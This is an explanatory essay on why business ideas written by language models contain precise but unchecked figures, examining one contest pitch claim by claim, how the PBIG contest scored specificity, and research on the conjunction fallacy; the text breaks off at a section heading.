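# Specificity and plausibility in language-model outputs: why generated business ideas sound precise without being checked

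## One generated business idea, claim by claim

Companies now use large language models, which are computer programs that write text, to draft business ideas. These short proposals describe a product, its potential customers, the problem it would solve and the money at stake. They are often full of figures. A single paragraph may give the share of customers who have the problem, its yearly cost and the size of the market, with a precision that most readers associate with research, though in many cases nobody did any. The model wrote the figures the same way it wrote the words around them, and they may be right, wrong or too loosely defined to be either.

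This has some practical importance because someone has to decide which generated ideas deserve investment, often starting with only the text. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) identify this evaluation as the bottleneck in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, because a model can produce product ideas in large numbers.

### The VerticalIQ pitch

VerticalIQ, a proposed chatbot for company IT helpdesks, is an ordinary example of a generated business idea. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote it for Product Business Idea Generation from Patents (PBIG), a 2025 contest in which systems turned patents into product ideas. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2025) include it in *MK2 at PBIG Competition* as a sample of their team's output.

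The customers are helpdesks in organisations with more than 10,000 employees. When an employee reports a problem, the helpdesk opens a record called a ticket and passes it to a team of technicians. According to the pitch, 40% of tickets go to the wrong team, causing an average delay of six hours per ticket and a loss of $15 million a year. The chatbot would use a patented method to sort and answer requests, cut misrouting by 70% and save $10 million a year. The pitch also values the market for IT service management (ITSM), the software and services with which organisations run their IT support, at "$10B+". It makes all these claims within the contest's 300-character limit for a product description. Two further fields cover implementation and differentiation from rival products, but there is no field for sources.

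### What a language model does

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers train it on a huge collection of text, adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the next word or word fragment well. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It doesn't consult any documents during this process. The parameters retain some information about facts that occur often in the training text, so a model can name the capital of France without looking it up, but they seldom retain where a fact came from.

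The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model to start from. It can be a one-line question or several pages of instructions with documents attached. The prompt for VerticalIQ consisted of a patent and a long set of instructions, including one to state the problem and the benefits in numbers where possible.

Many systems also include a search tool that fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt, so the model can take a figure from a page and cite that page. PBIG's rules allowed this (Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*), but Xu and colleagues did not use search. Their pipeline relied on the patent and what the model had learned in training, so if a figure in the pitch is not in the patent, the model produced it from its parameters.

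### Sorting the claims

A claim is the smallest part of a text that can be true or false by itself. Each sentence of the pitch contains several claims, which need different kinds of support. Some are about the patent, some are about the world today, and some are forecasts. The pitch also includes choices about the product's design, which can be sensible or foolish but not true or false.

| Content of the pitch | Kind | What would support it | Support in the pitch |
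|---|---|---|---|
| The patented method uses a keyword set for each subject area and a confidence score | Fact about the patent | The patent's text | Cites claims 1, 5 and 8 |
| Patent protection blocks copying | Fact about the patent | A legal reading of the patent | None |
| 40% of tickets go to the wrong team | Fact about the world | Ticket logs from large organisations | None |
| The delay averages six hours | Fact about the world | Resolution times for misrouted and other tickets | None |
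| The loss is $15 million a year | Fact about the world | Ticket volume, working time lost, cost per hour | None |
| The ITSM market exceeds $10 billion | Fact about the world | A market estimate with a stated scope | None |
| Only VerticalIQ uses this kind of routing | Fact about the world | Technical documentation for rival products | Names one rival |
| Misrouting will fall by 70% | Forecast | A trial against an existing helpdesk | None |
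| The customer will save $10 million a year | Forecast | The same trial, with cost accounts | Arithmetic only |
| Sell to organisations with over 10,000 employees | Design choice | Interviews with likely buyers | No reason given |
| Divide requests into areas such as networking, software and hardware | Design choice | A sample of real requests | No reason given |

The claims about the patent are the best supported. Xu and colleagues do not name the patent, but it is very probably SAP's *Enhanced chatbot intelligence*, which the US patent office granted in October 2024 and whose claims 1, 5 and 8 fit the pitch. The pitch describes SAP's method fairly well. The chatbot first assigns the user to a "vertical", a subject area such as software engineering or sales, based on the user's role or earlier sessions. It then interprets the message with that vertical's keywords and computes a confidence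 score for the interpretation. If the score is below a threshold, it tries the keywords of another vertical.

The pitch then goes further than the patent. SAP's method chooses the vocabulary a chatbot uses to understand and answer a message. Passing a ticket to the right team of technicians is a separate task, and the patent contains no figures for misrouting, delays or savings. The pitch mixes the two tasks, applying its 70% reduction to "misrouting" in one field and to "misclassification" in another. These are different quantities, because a chatbot can interpret a request correctly and still send it to the wrong team if its list of teams is out of date. The claim about copying is weak for a different reason. A patent gives exclusive rights to its owner, so if SAP owns this one, it would also block the makers of VerticalIQ until they obtained a licence.

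Of the factual claims, the 40% matters most because the case for the product rests on it. Helpdesk records could test it. *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021) describes a company helpdesk that received about 350 issue reports a day and had between 47 and 57 development teams to choose from. Wrongly assigned reports were passed between teams until they reached the right one. A log from a helpdesk like that would give a misrouting rate, and logs from several would be better. Published rates for related work vary widely. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 14.3% of the incidents that people had detected were reassigned. *Neural Knowledge Extraction From Cloud Service Incidents* (2020) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that the rate for online services at Microsoft can be as high as 91.58%. This range is too wide to test the 40% figure,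 since most other percentages would also fall within it.

The six-hour delay is hard to test because the pitch doesn't specify whether the average covers all tickets or only the misrouted ones. HappySignals' *The Real Cost of Reassigning IT Service Desk Tickets* has the kind of data that would help, drawn from 440,976 responses by users of IT support. Users whose tickets were never passed to another team member estimated that they lost 2 hours 6 minutes on average. Comparing that figure with the estimates of users whose tickets were passed on would give a rough idea of the time lost to misrouting. It would be only rough because tickets can also move between colleagues in the right team, and the time users feel they have lost is not the same as the actual delay.

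The $15 million figure holds up in a rough calculation. Suppose an hour of an employee's time costs $50 and every hour of delay is an hour of lost work. A six-hour delay then costs $300, so $15 million corresponds to 50,000 misrouted tickets a year. If those are 40% of the total, the helpdesk handles 125,000 tickets a year, or about one per employee per month in an organisation of 10,000. That volume isn't absurd, but the hourly cost is an assumption, the pitch gives no ticket volume, and most people waiting for IT support find something else to do.

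The "$10B+" market figure has better support. It agrees with Fortune Business Insights' *ITSM Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* (2025), which values the global market at $11.91 billion in 2024 and $13.58 billion in 2025. However, this is one commercial vendor's estimate, and it covers all of IT service management, including areas such as configuration and change management where there is little market for a helpdesk chatbot. The claim about rivals would take more work to check. The pitch gives ServiceNow's Virtual Agent as an example of an inferior product, without any comparison, but the word "only" extends the claim to all ten vendors that Matchett, Doheny and Hundal (2025) evaluate in *Magic Quadrant for AI Applications in IT Service Management*.

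The forecasts are in the same flat tone as the rest of the pitch. No one had built VerticalIQ, so the 70% cannot be a measurement of its performance. It could have been an estimate from trials of similar products, but the pitch cites none. The $10 million saving adds no information because it is roughly 70% of $15 million ($10.5 million), assuming that costs fall in proportion to misrouting. An error in either input would make the saving wrong too.

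### Terms, and where they come apart

Specificity is how much a statement narrows the possibilities. "Forty per cent of tickets" rules out far more than "many tickets" does. In idea contests, the word has a related meaning, which is how clearly a reader can picture one concrete product. Plausibility is how believable a statement seems to a reader who has not checked it. Grounding is the link between a claim and an identifiable source or observation that supports it. Verification is comparing a claim with evidence, whether a person or a machine does it. A claim is true if it agrees with the facts, even if nobody knows that it does. Unsupported detail is a specific claim for which the writer, human or model, has no source, though the claim may still be true.

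A claim can have some of these properties without the others, though they are easy to treat as one because claims in a good market report tend to have them all. "Some helpdesk tickets go to the wrong team" is true and easy to ground, but far too vague to justify building anything. "The patent office granted SAP's patent on 14 October 2024" is precise and believable but false, since the date was 15 October. Microsoft's 91.58% is exact to two decimal places and has a source, yet many readers would doubt it on first hearing. The pitch's 40% is easy to believe but has no source.

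The market-size claim shows that being grounded in a source is different from being true. The pitch's figure looks about right but came without a source, whereas an analyst who faithfully cites a vendor's estimate will repeat any mistake the vendor made. A source may also be real but irrelevant. If an editor replaced the 40% with 14.3% and cited the study of cloud incidents, the new number would have a respectable reference, but the pitch would be no better grounded. The study concerns failures in cloud services, while the helpdesks that would buy VerticalIQ handle requests from employees, such as those who cannot log in.

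Verification is independent of the rest because it is something a person or program does. A reference may go unopened, and a reader can check a claim that has no reference, as with the market figure. A claim may also fail the check, as with the date of the patent. The six-hour delay is exact and believable, but Xu and colleagues do not describe anyone comparing it with a ticket log.

A writer is well calibrated when the confidence they express matches the share of their claims that prove correct. Someone who is "80% sure" of each of fifty claims is well calibrated if about forty are correct. One pitch contains too few claims to measure this, but the VerticalIQ pitch shows how the problem arises. It expresses the same confidence in a market size that anyone could look up as in the performance of a product that does not exist.

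### The argument

There is a four-premise argument that such text should be common and should do well when people choose between ideas.

1. Raters score specificity from the text, without checking its claims.
2. Readers take detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject.
3. A language model can write detail without the knowledge that detail normally signals.
4. Selecting outputs by such ratings favours unsupported detail.

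Therefore the precision of a generated idea is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

The rubric that Hirota and colleagues published in 2026 illustrates the first premise. An idea earns the top mark for specificity when "a single concrete product can be clearly imagined", and human raters gave VerticalIQ two 3s and two 4s out of 4. Changing the 40% to 4% would leave the product just as easy to imagine. The second premise describes a habit that is reasonable among people, since a consultant who writes "40%" has usually read a source and expects the client to ask what it was. People are misled by this habit only where the third premise holds, as it plainly does for VerticalIQ's 70%.

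The fourth premise depends on how checking limits specificity. A writer who checks can include only the figures they find and has to leave gaps or hedge elsewhere, while a model that does not check can fill every gap. If a manager generates a hundred pitches and keeps the five most specific, the unchecked ones have an advantage unrelated to their quality. The premise would fail if raters looked up the figures before scoring or marked down numbers without a source.

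Bayes' rule can be used to measure how weakly precise figures indicate that somebody checked a pitch. Seeing such figures multiplies the odds of a check by the share of checked pitches that contain them, divided by the share of unchecked pitches that do. Suppose, using invented rates, that somebody checks one pitch in five. If human analysts put precise figures into 90% of the pitches they check and 30% of those they don't, the ratio is 3, and seeing figures raises the probability of a check from 20% to 43%. If a model puts them into 90% of checked pitches and 80% of unchecked ones, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability rises only to 22%. Selecting pitches for specificity shrinks even that difference, because nearly every pitch selected contains precise figures, whether or not anyone checked it.

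## Specificity as idea contests score it

Premise 1 is that raters score specificity from the text without checking its claims. PBIG, the contest that produced VerticalIQ, allows a direct test because its organisers published both the scores and their instructions to raters.

The contest was part of AgentScen, a 2025 workshop on AI agents for scenario planning. Its organisers came from the Japanese companies Stockmark and Asahi Kasei and the research institute AIST. They released 150 US patents, 50 each from natural language processing (software that handles human language), computer science and materials chemistry. For each patent, a team's system proposed one product that a business could launch within three years. The title could run to 100 characters and each of the other three fields to 300, so the whole idea had to fit into 1,000 characters, or about 150 words. The organisers cut off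 any field that ran over, so the implementation field of the VerticalIQ pitch stops partway through the word "integration".

The workshop organisers listed six criteria as short questions on their task page (AgentScen, 2025). Hirota and colleagues turned these questions into numerical scales for the human raters and divided the rating between a technical group and a marketing group.

| Criterion | Scored by | What earns the top score |
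|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Both groups | The rater can picture one clearly defined product |
| Technical validity | Technical | A production-ready version is feasible |
| Innovativeness | Technical | The idea is highly innovative |
| Competitive advantage | Technical | The product depends on the patented technology, and rivals would struggle without it |
| Need validity | Marketing | Businesses would gain a lot in money and in other ways; for consumers, the need is severe or essential |
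| Market size | Marketing | Most companies, or nearly all households, need the product |

In the two computing fields, five of the organisers were the technical raters and seven Stockmark consultants were the marketing raters. In materials chemistry, four experts from Asahi Kasei did both jobs. The human raters scored ideas for only a sample of the patents, while three openly available language models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, judged all the submissions. The organisers ran each model five times and showed it each pair of ideas in both orders, to offset any preference for the idea shown first.

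The human raters also began by choosing the better of two ideas, but they agreed so rarely that the organisers had them score one idea at a time instead. The organisers then derived pairwise choices by comparing the scores each rater gave.

### What the scale measures

The specificity scale runs from 0 to 4, and the organisers illustrated the upper three marks with examples.

| Score | Meaning | Organisers' example |
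|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rater cannot judge, or lacks the background | None |
| 1 | The text is not readable as language | None |
| 2 | Readable, but no concrete product comes to mind | "A platform contributing to carbon neutrality" |
| 3 | One or more products come to mind, with some ambiguity | "A tool for obtaining user insight from social media" |
| 4 | One clearly defined product comes to mind | "A washing machine operable by voice commands" |

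The washing machine earns full marks without any figures. The task page's own example doesn't rely on figures either. Helping researchers "manage references" is more specific than helping them "do research" because the task is narrower. VerticalIQ's pitch is full of numbers, but two of its four raters still gave it a 3. The scale therefore measures clarity, and figures are neither necessary nor sufficient for the top mark.

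This supports the first premise but also limits it. Raters can score specificity without checking anything, because they can picture a product without evidence. But they are not told to reward precise numbers, so if unsupported figures help an idea in a contest like this, they must do so partly in some way other than by raising its specificity score.

A specific figure can raise an idea's score on the business version of need validity, where the top mark requires a large "quantitative" return as well as a qualitative one. A pitch that promises to save $10 million a year offers such a quantitative return. A rater may discount the promise, but the scale has no mark for a large, unsubstantiated return, and no other criterion covers the accuracy of stated figures.

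The guidelines allowed raters to use Google or ChatGPT to help judge feasibility and market need, but Hirota and colleagues did not require this and do not report how often raters did it. The marketing group had less information than the technical group because the guidelines excluded even the patent's title and abstract from the market evaluation. The organisers published one judging prompt for the language models, which contains the patent, two ideas and a criterion. A model using only that prompt could compare a pitch with its patent, but it had no information to test a claim about helpdesk tickets.

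*Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas automatically, uses a stricter rubric. Judges score "groundedness" on a 10-point scale, based on whether each core claim, including the expected gains, traces to a named paper or an empirical result. VerticalIQ's 40% and 70% figures would score poorly.

### The gate

Specificity is one of six criteria in PBIG, but it has extra influence because human raters scored it first. If they gave an idea 2 or less for specificity, they stopped, so the idea received no score for technical validity, innovativeness, need or market size. Technical raters also skipped innovativeness if they thought the patent did not suit the product, and marketing raters skipped market size if they saw little need.

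*PBIG-DATA* (広田, 谷口 and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese-language paper on the contest's ratings, gives the organisers' practical reason for this. In a preliminary experiment, raters could not give vague or unworkable ideas meaningful scores on the other criteria. It is hard to estimate how many companies need "a platform contributing to carbon neutrality" without knowing what the platform does.

Other evaluators give detail a smaller role. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams that used generative AI for creative work, experts rated each proposal's elaboration separately, and it made up 15% of the overall creativity score, compared with 70% for originality. A sketchy proposal with a very original premise could still do well in that study, whereas in PBIG its premise would not have been scored.

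However, teams have little reason to invent figures to pass the gate, because a score of 3 is enough. The organisers' example of a 3 is a tool for getting user insight from social media. With every number removed, VerticalIQ would be "a chatbot that sorts and answers IT requests from employees of large companies", which is at least as clear as that example.

### Does specificity drive validity?

Under the heading "Specificity Drives Validity", Hirota and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the contest. They report that more specific ideas tended to score better on most other criteria, and they take this to confirm that concrete ideas are easier to evaluate and more likely to seem feasible and valuable. If so, a team that makes its pitch more specific could expect higher scores on most of the other criteria too.

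The evidence for this is weak. The organisers report no correlation coefficient, and the design of the contest makes any correlation difficult to interpret. Every idea that human raters scored for technical validity had already passed the gate with a 3 or a 4, so the comparison is only between those two marks. If the organisers instead counted ideas stopped at the gate as losing on the later criteria, the contest rules alone would have produced the correlation. Hirota and colleagues do not explain how they treated those ideas.

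The same raters also scored several criteria, which can make the criteria look correlated even when they are unrelated across the ideas. Suppose a lenient rater gives every idea 4 for specificity and 3 for technical validity, while a strict rater gives every idea 3 and 2. Pooling their scores produces a perfect correlation between the two criteria, even though each rater scored every idea the same.

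The published rankings allow a rough check of the organisers' statement. In computer science, human raters ranked the team ditlab first on specificity but last of three on technical validity, need validity and market size. In materials chemistry, ditlab came first on specificity and fourth of five on technical validity. Language processing was the only field where one team, MK2, led on both. These results are not what one would expect if specificity had a strong effect on perceived validity, but they don't refute the organisers' statement, because rankings of whole teams can hide a relationship between specificity and validity across individual ideas.

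*InnoEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for research ideas. Clarity correlated positively with every other criterion, which the paper explains by treating clarity as a prerequisite for the rest. That is reasonable, since readers cannot give credit for a merit they have not understood. But the correlation may also arise because capable writers, human or model, produce ideas that are both clearer and better. In that case, making a weak idea clearer would not improve it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rewrite the same ideas at different levels of detail and give each version to different raters.

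### What the results show

PBIG ranked its systems with Elo ratings, a method from chess. A system gains points when raters prefer its idea to another system's and loses points when they don't, and it gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. On the usual Elo scale, a system with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of comparisons.

Xu and colleagues' team, MK2, wrote the VerticalIQ prompt. MK2's closest competitor in the human ratings of specificity was ditlab, from Japan's DENSO IT Laboratory. *Collaborative Invention*, by Terao and Tachioka, describes ditlab's system and gives the number of systems in each ranking.

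| Field | MK2, LLM judges | ditlab, LLM judges | MK2, humans | ditlab, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 1215 (1st of 7) | 1150 (2nd) | 1044 (1st of 4) | 1036 (2nd) |
| Computer science | 1170 (1st of 5) | 1082 (2nd) | 995 (2nd of 3) | 1020 (1st) |
| Materials chemistry | 1184 (1st of 7) | 1067 (3rd) | 1010 (3rd of 5) | 1047 (1st) |

LLM judges ranked MK2 first on specificity in all three fields, with leads that correspond to winning roughly 60% of comparisons with the runner-up. Human raters ranked it first in one field, second in another and third in the remaining one. That first place was nearly a tie, since an eight-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%.

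An Elo rating has meaning only within the set of comparisons that produced it, so the same number can mean different things in two columns. MK2's specificity rating is 171 points higher from LLM judges than from people, but this doesn't show that the LLM judges valued its specificity that much more. The two groups compared different numbers of systems on different numbers of patents, and when ratings start equal and move a little after each comparison, fewer comparisons tend to leave them closer together. Positions and gaps within a column are still informative.

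MK2 and ditlab both used GPT-4.1 to write their final ideas, which makes them useful to compare. MK2 prompted the model for quantified problems and benefits, and its three published samples are full of them. Its proposal for GearXcel, car gears made of a plastic called polyacetal, includes figures for lifetime under load, coefficient of friction, strength and market value. Terao and Tachioka's final sample ideas for ditlab have almost no figures. They describe SnapGear Pro, also polyacetal gears, as offering "quieter, longer-lasting, maintenance-light performance" for "collaborative robots and automated machinery". Yet human raters put ditlab ahead of MK2 on specificity in two of the three fields.

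This suggests that experts do not need numbers to find an idea concrete, but it is weak evidence about the effect of numbers. Terao and Tachioka chose the samples that refinement had improved the most, so these may be unusual. The two systems also differed in more than their use of numbers. Ditlab compared several drafts of each idea and revised the best one with access to an alternative from another model.

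Market-size ratings suggest that figures alone don't always win experts over. MK2's prompt invited an indicative market value, and its product description for VerticalIQ ends with "$10B+". In language processing, however, human raters gave MK2 a market-size rating of 921, against 1,048 for the leading team, TrustAI. That gap corresponds to losing about two comparisons in three. Hirota and colleagues list MK2 third, but it was probably last of the four systems. Their list omits one system, which would have a rating of about 1,007 if the four ratings averaged 1,000, as they did in computer science.

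The wording of the scale may explain the low rating. Raters were judging how many companies or households would need the product, while the pitch gave a sum of money. A market worth billions can consist of a few hundred large buyers. MK2's prompt also required a narrowly defined group of users, which helps with specificity but counts against a product on a scale where the top mark is for products most companies need. The dollar figures did not make up for having few customers on this criterion. Nobody rated the same ideas with the figures removed, so it is unknown whether MK2 would have done even worse without them.

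### The ratings of VerticalIQ

Xu and colleagues published the individual human scores for VerticalIQ, which show how differently people judged the same 1,000 characters. Four raters, two from each group, scored its specificity, and all four scores passed the gate.

The two technical raters gave the idea 1 and 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, where 1 means an application that is already known. They gave it 2 and 3 out of 4 for technical validity, so both thought a prototype was possible, but one expected it to be difficult. For competitive advantage, they gave it 4 and 1, the highest and lowest possible scores. The rater who gave it a 4 accepted that the product depended on the patent and that rivals would struggle to copy it without the patented technology, while the other accepted neither point.

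The two marketing raters gave the corporate helpdesk chatbot 1 and 5 for need, and 2 and 4 for market size. Each scale stops at 3, so the scores above 3 are probably sums of two sub-scores, one for businesses and one for consumers. If so, at least 2 of the 5 points for need were for consumers, which is odd for a corporate product. The rater may have counted employees as consumers. Under the contest's rules, the other rater's 1 for need should have ended the marketing evaluation, but that rater seems to have continued, because a market-size score of 2 appears in the same position.

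Both marketing raters read that misrouted tickets cost $15 million a year. One rated the need near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top. The scores come without reasons, so the first rater may have disbelieved the figure, or believed it and thought the problem unimportant to a company of that size. A score sheet with a separate "figure not credible" answer would have distinguished between these two explanations.

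### How far experts agree

Such differences are typical of the contest. Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree about the same idea with how much they would disagree if their scores were shuffled among the ideas:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the 2025 results, alpha for specificity was 0.185 in language processing, −0.155 in computer science and 0.049 in materials chemistry.

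A larger sample gave similar results. In 2026, Hirota and colleagues released PBIG-DATA, a collection of 3,109 expert scores for 307 ideas from the contest. They required every expert to have at least five years of professional experience in the field. Technical experts also needed peer-reviewed publications, and business experts a background in consulting or in developing new business. Alpha for specificity was 0.06, −0.11 and 0.04 in the three fields. It was much higher for innovativeness, which sounds more subjective, at 0.33, 0.47 and 0.46. Hirota and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on an overall impression than on a judgement that requires them to examine the details of a patent and a product. They offer this to explain the low agreement on technical validity, but it does not obviously apply to specificity, since picturing a product is also an overall impression.

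Part of the explanation may be that nearly all the ideas were fairly concrete. In the three samples that Xu and colleagues published, VerticalIQ scored 3, 3, 4 and 4 for specificity; PrivataQuery, a tool for analysing encrypted financial data, scored 3, 4, 3 and 3; and GearXcel scored 4, 4, 3 and 4. All twelve scores clear the gate, so the raters were unanimous in the decision that mattered most. They disagreed only about whether "some ambiguity remains". But 10 of the 18 pairs of scores for the same idea differ, or 56%, compared with 55% of all possible pairs of the twelve scores. Alpha is therefore −0.02, which looks like complete disagreement about specificity. Three samples chosen by the team itself cannot show that this happened throughout the data, but they do show that raters can agree about which ideas are too vague to consider even when alpha is near zero.

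Hirota and colleagues also used a coarser measure of agreement. For each pair of experts, they took the ideas that each had scored above their own median and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ideas on both lists divided by the number on either. Agreement was higher by this measure in many cases, and they conclude that experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger but use the scale differently. The improvement is smaller than it looks, though, because alpha is about 0 for raters who score at random, whereas two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about one third.

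The claim that raters have different but stable standards has better support. A language model that had seen an expert's earlier scores generally predicted that expert's other scores better than one that had seen colleagues' scores. Of the four criteria used in a study in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), specificity also showed the widest spread between lenient and strict raters. If a company picks ideas by their specificity scores, the difference between a 3 and a 4 may therefore depend more on the rater than on the idea.

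### Specificity in earlier research

Researchers were scoring specificity long before language models could generate business ideas. *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (Dean, Hender and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 90 studies of creativity and idea generation and found that their definitions of quality varied too much to compare the studies easily. It proposed four dimensions (novelty, workability, relevance and specificity), each with two sub-dimensions and a written description for every point on the scale. Different raters agreed closely when they used these scales on different problems.

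That result makes it harder to blame the concept of specificity for PBIG's low agreement. The ideas being rated may be responsible. Ideas from a brainstorming session can range from a single phrase to a worked-out plan, and raters can more easily agree on differences that large. PBIG's entries all came from language models, filled the same four fields and ran up against the same character limits.

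Dean and colleagues' definition of specificity has little to do with evidence. According to *In Need of Creative Mobile Service Ideas?* (Kuzmickaja, Wang and colleagues, 2015), Dean and colleagues call an idea specific if it is "clear and worked out in detail", and they recommended measuring specificity only when it is a main focus of a study. Kuzmickaja and colleagues therefore left it out when they compared 400 mobile service ideas from children with 400 from adults. PBIG, however, made specificity an entrance requirement.

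Related measures depend even less on evidence. According to *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024), researchers typically measure elaboration (the detail, clarity or sophistication of an idea's description) by counting words or weighting rare ones. An invented statistic adds as much to a word count as a measured one. People also rate ideas more highly when they are expressed in more words, as Kornish and Jones (2021) showed in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*.

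PBIG's character limits restrict that advantage, since no team could win by writing three pages. The limits may also encourage writers who want to seem thorough to use figures. "40% of tickets misrouted" takes 24 characters, while explaining how the rate was measured, at which companies and in which year, could easily fill the whole description field.

Fact-checking has not become a standard part of evaluation since then. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla et al., 2025) covers 61 studies in which language models helped people develop ideas. The most frequent criteria for judging the ideas were novelty, relevance and functionality. This is understandable because the field grew out of brainstorming, where an idea was usually a suggestion such as "put a handle on it", with no factual claims to verify. A generated pitch also makes claims about the market, and scales designed for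 suggestions don't measure whether those claims are true.

### The case for screening on specificity

A good defence of PBIG's approach is that concrete ideas are easier to check and therefore easier to reject. Nobody can show that "a platform contributing to carbon neutrality" will fail, because the phrase doesn't specify what the platform would do. With a voice-operated washing machine, an engineer can estimate the cost of the microphone, a lawyer can search for existing patents and a shopkeeper can say whether customers have asked for one. On this view, a precise claim is more useful than a vague one even if it is unsupported. A sceptical buyer who reads "40% of tickets go to the wrong team" knows which number to look up.

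The materials chemistry results fit this defence. GearXcel's claims were precise enough for a specialist to dispute, including a lifetime under load of more than 2,000 hours, compared with less than 1,000 for current gears. Despite giving it high marks for specificity, the Asahi Kasei experts marked it down on other criteria, with 3, 2 and 1 for technical validity and a 1 from each of the three who scored innovativeness. The scores don't show whether they objected to particular figures. Across the field, MK2 came first with LLM judges on five of the six criteria and with human experts on none. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their ideas, though well structured, did not fully meet the experts' expectations for technical accuracy and scientific plausibility.

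This defence depends on having such experts and on their looking at the claims. Asahi Kasei is a chemical company, so its experts could judge a claim about plastic gears from years of experience. Few people know from experience what share of tickets goes to the wrong team in companies with more than 10,000 employees. A rater who doubted VerticalIQ's 40% would have had to find a ticket log to check it, and the contest did not reward raters for doing so.

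## Plausibility: why added detail persuades while making error likelier

A rater without a ticket log can still judge whether "40% of tickets go to the wrong team" sounds right. Premise 2 predicts that the figure will make the pitch more persuasive, because readers take detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Psychologists have tested several versions of this idea, mostly on people judging what other people had told them. The results largely support it, but only for readers who have no reason to doubt the source. Added detail also makes a text more likely to contain an error, because each extra claim could be wrong.

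### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a statement that joins two claims with "and". The conjunction rule is that it can never be more probable than either claim alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds whether or not A and B are related, because the second factor is a probability and cannot exceed 1. "Helpdesks misroute many tickets, and this costs a large company $15 million a year" cannot be more probable than "helpdesks misroute many tickets", because the first statement is true only when the second is.

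The probability that every detail is right can fall quickly as the list grows. Besides its choice of customers, the VerticalIQ pitch contains six figures: 40%, six hours, $15 million, 70%, $10 million and "$10B+". Suppose each has a 70% chance of being right (close enough to the truth for a buyer's purposes), whether or not the others are right. The chance that all six are right is then 0.7^6, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 90%, each figure would need to be about 98% likely to be right.

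The six figures are not all independent. The saving follows from the loss and the 70% cut, so if those two are right, the saving is too. That leaves five independent figures and raises the chance that all six are right to 17%. If the six were either all right or all wrong, that chance would be 70%. A buyer doesn't need every figure to be right, since the product could be worth buying even if the pitch is wrong about the market. But the argument for the product depends on at least the misrouting rate, the delay and the 70% cut, and three independent figures that each have a 70% chance of being right have only a 34% chance of all being right.

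### When the longer story seems likelier

People often judge a statement more probable after detail has been added to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The researchers asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

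Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer the easier question of how well each description fits their picture of Linda. Feminism fits and bank work doesn't, so adding that she is a feminist improves the match while making the statement less likely to be true.

The students' answer would be sensible if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of excluding this reading. When students rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the longer one higher. This fell to 57% when the shorter statement was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". When asked which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the longer one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the rate on the rating task was 36%. These lower rates suggest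 that wording and inattention explain part of the original 85%, but leave much of it unexplained.

Even doctors judging medical cases rated a pair of symptoms as more probable than one of those symptoms alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which commonly causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. In direct comparisons across five such cases, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the rare symptom alone. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 doctors said they had understood that a patient with each listed symptom might also have others, so they had not misread the question. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a later review, covers more than three decades of such studies and concludes that the error is robust and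 affects experts as much as laypeople.

Business pitches are closer to the experiments on forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. No forecaster saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction. PBIG's human raters were in a similar position when they scored one idea at a time.

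An added detail makes a claim seem more probable when it fits what the reader already believes or supplies a cause, but not every detail does. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch of Linda's personality and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, 29% made the error.

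In the VerticalIQ pitch, tickets go to the wrong team, which makes employees wait, which costs the company money. The Istanbul experiment suggests that a reader might find a $15 million loss more believable when the pitch attributes it to misrouted tickets. The Linda and Poland examples don't test whether "40%" is more persuasive than "many", because neither compares figures.

In one of their smaller studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more representative of women at Stanford to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds or more than 135 pounds, and 68% chose the one-pound range. But when they asked a different group which women were more numerous, 78% correctly chose those over 135 pounds. A precise figure near the middle of what people expect can seem typical even though few cases match it exactly. The second group's answers show that people can recognize how few cases match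 when asked about the number of cases.

### Figures that agree with one another

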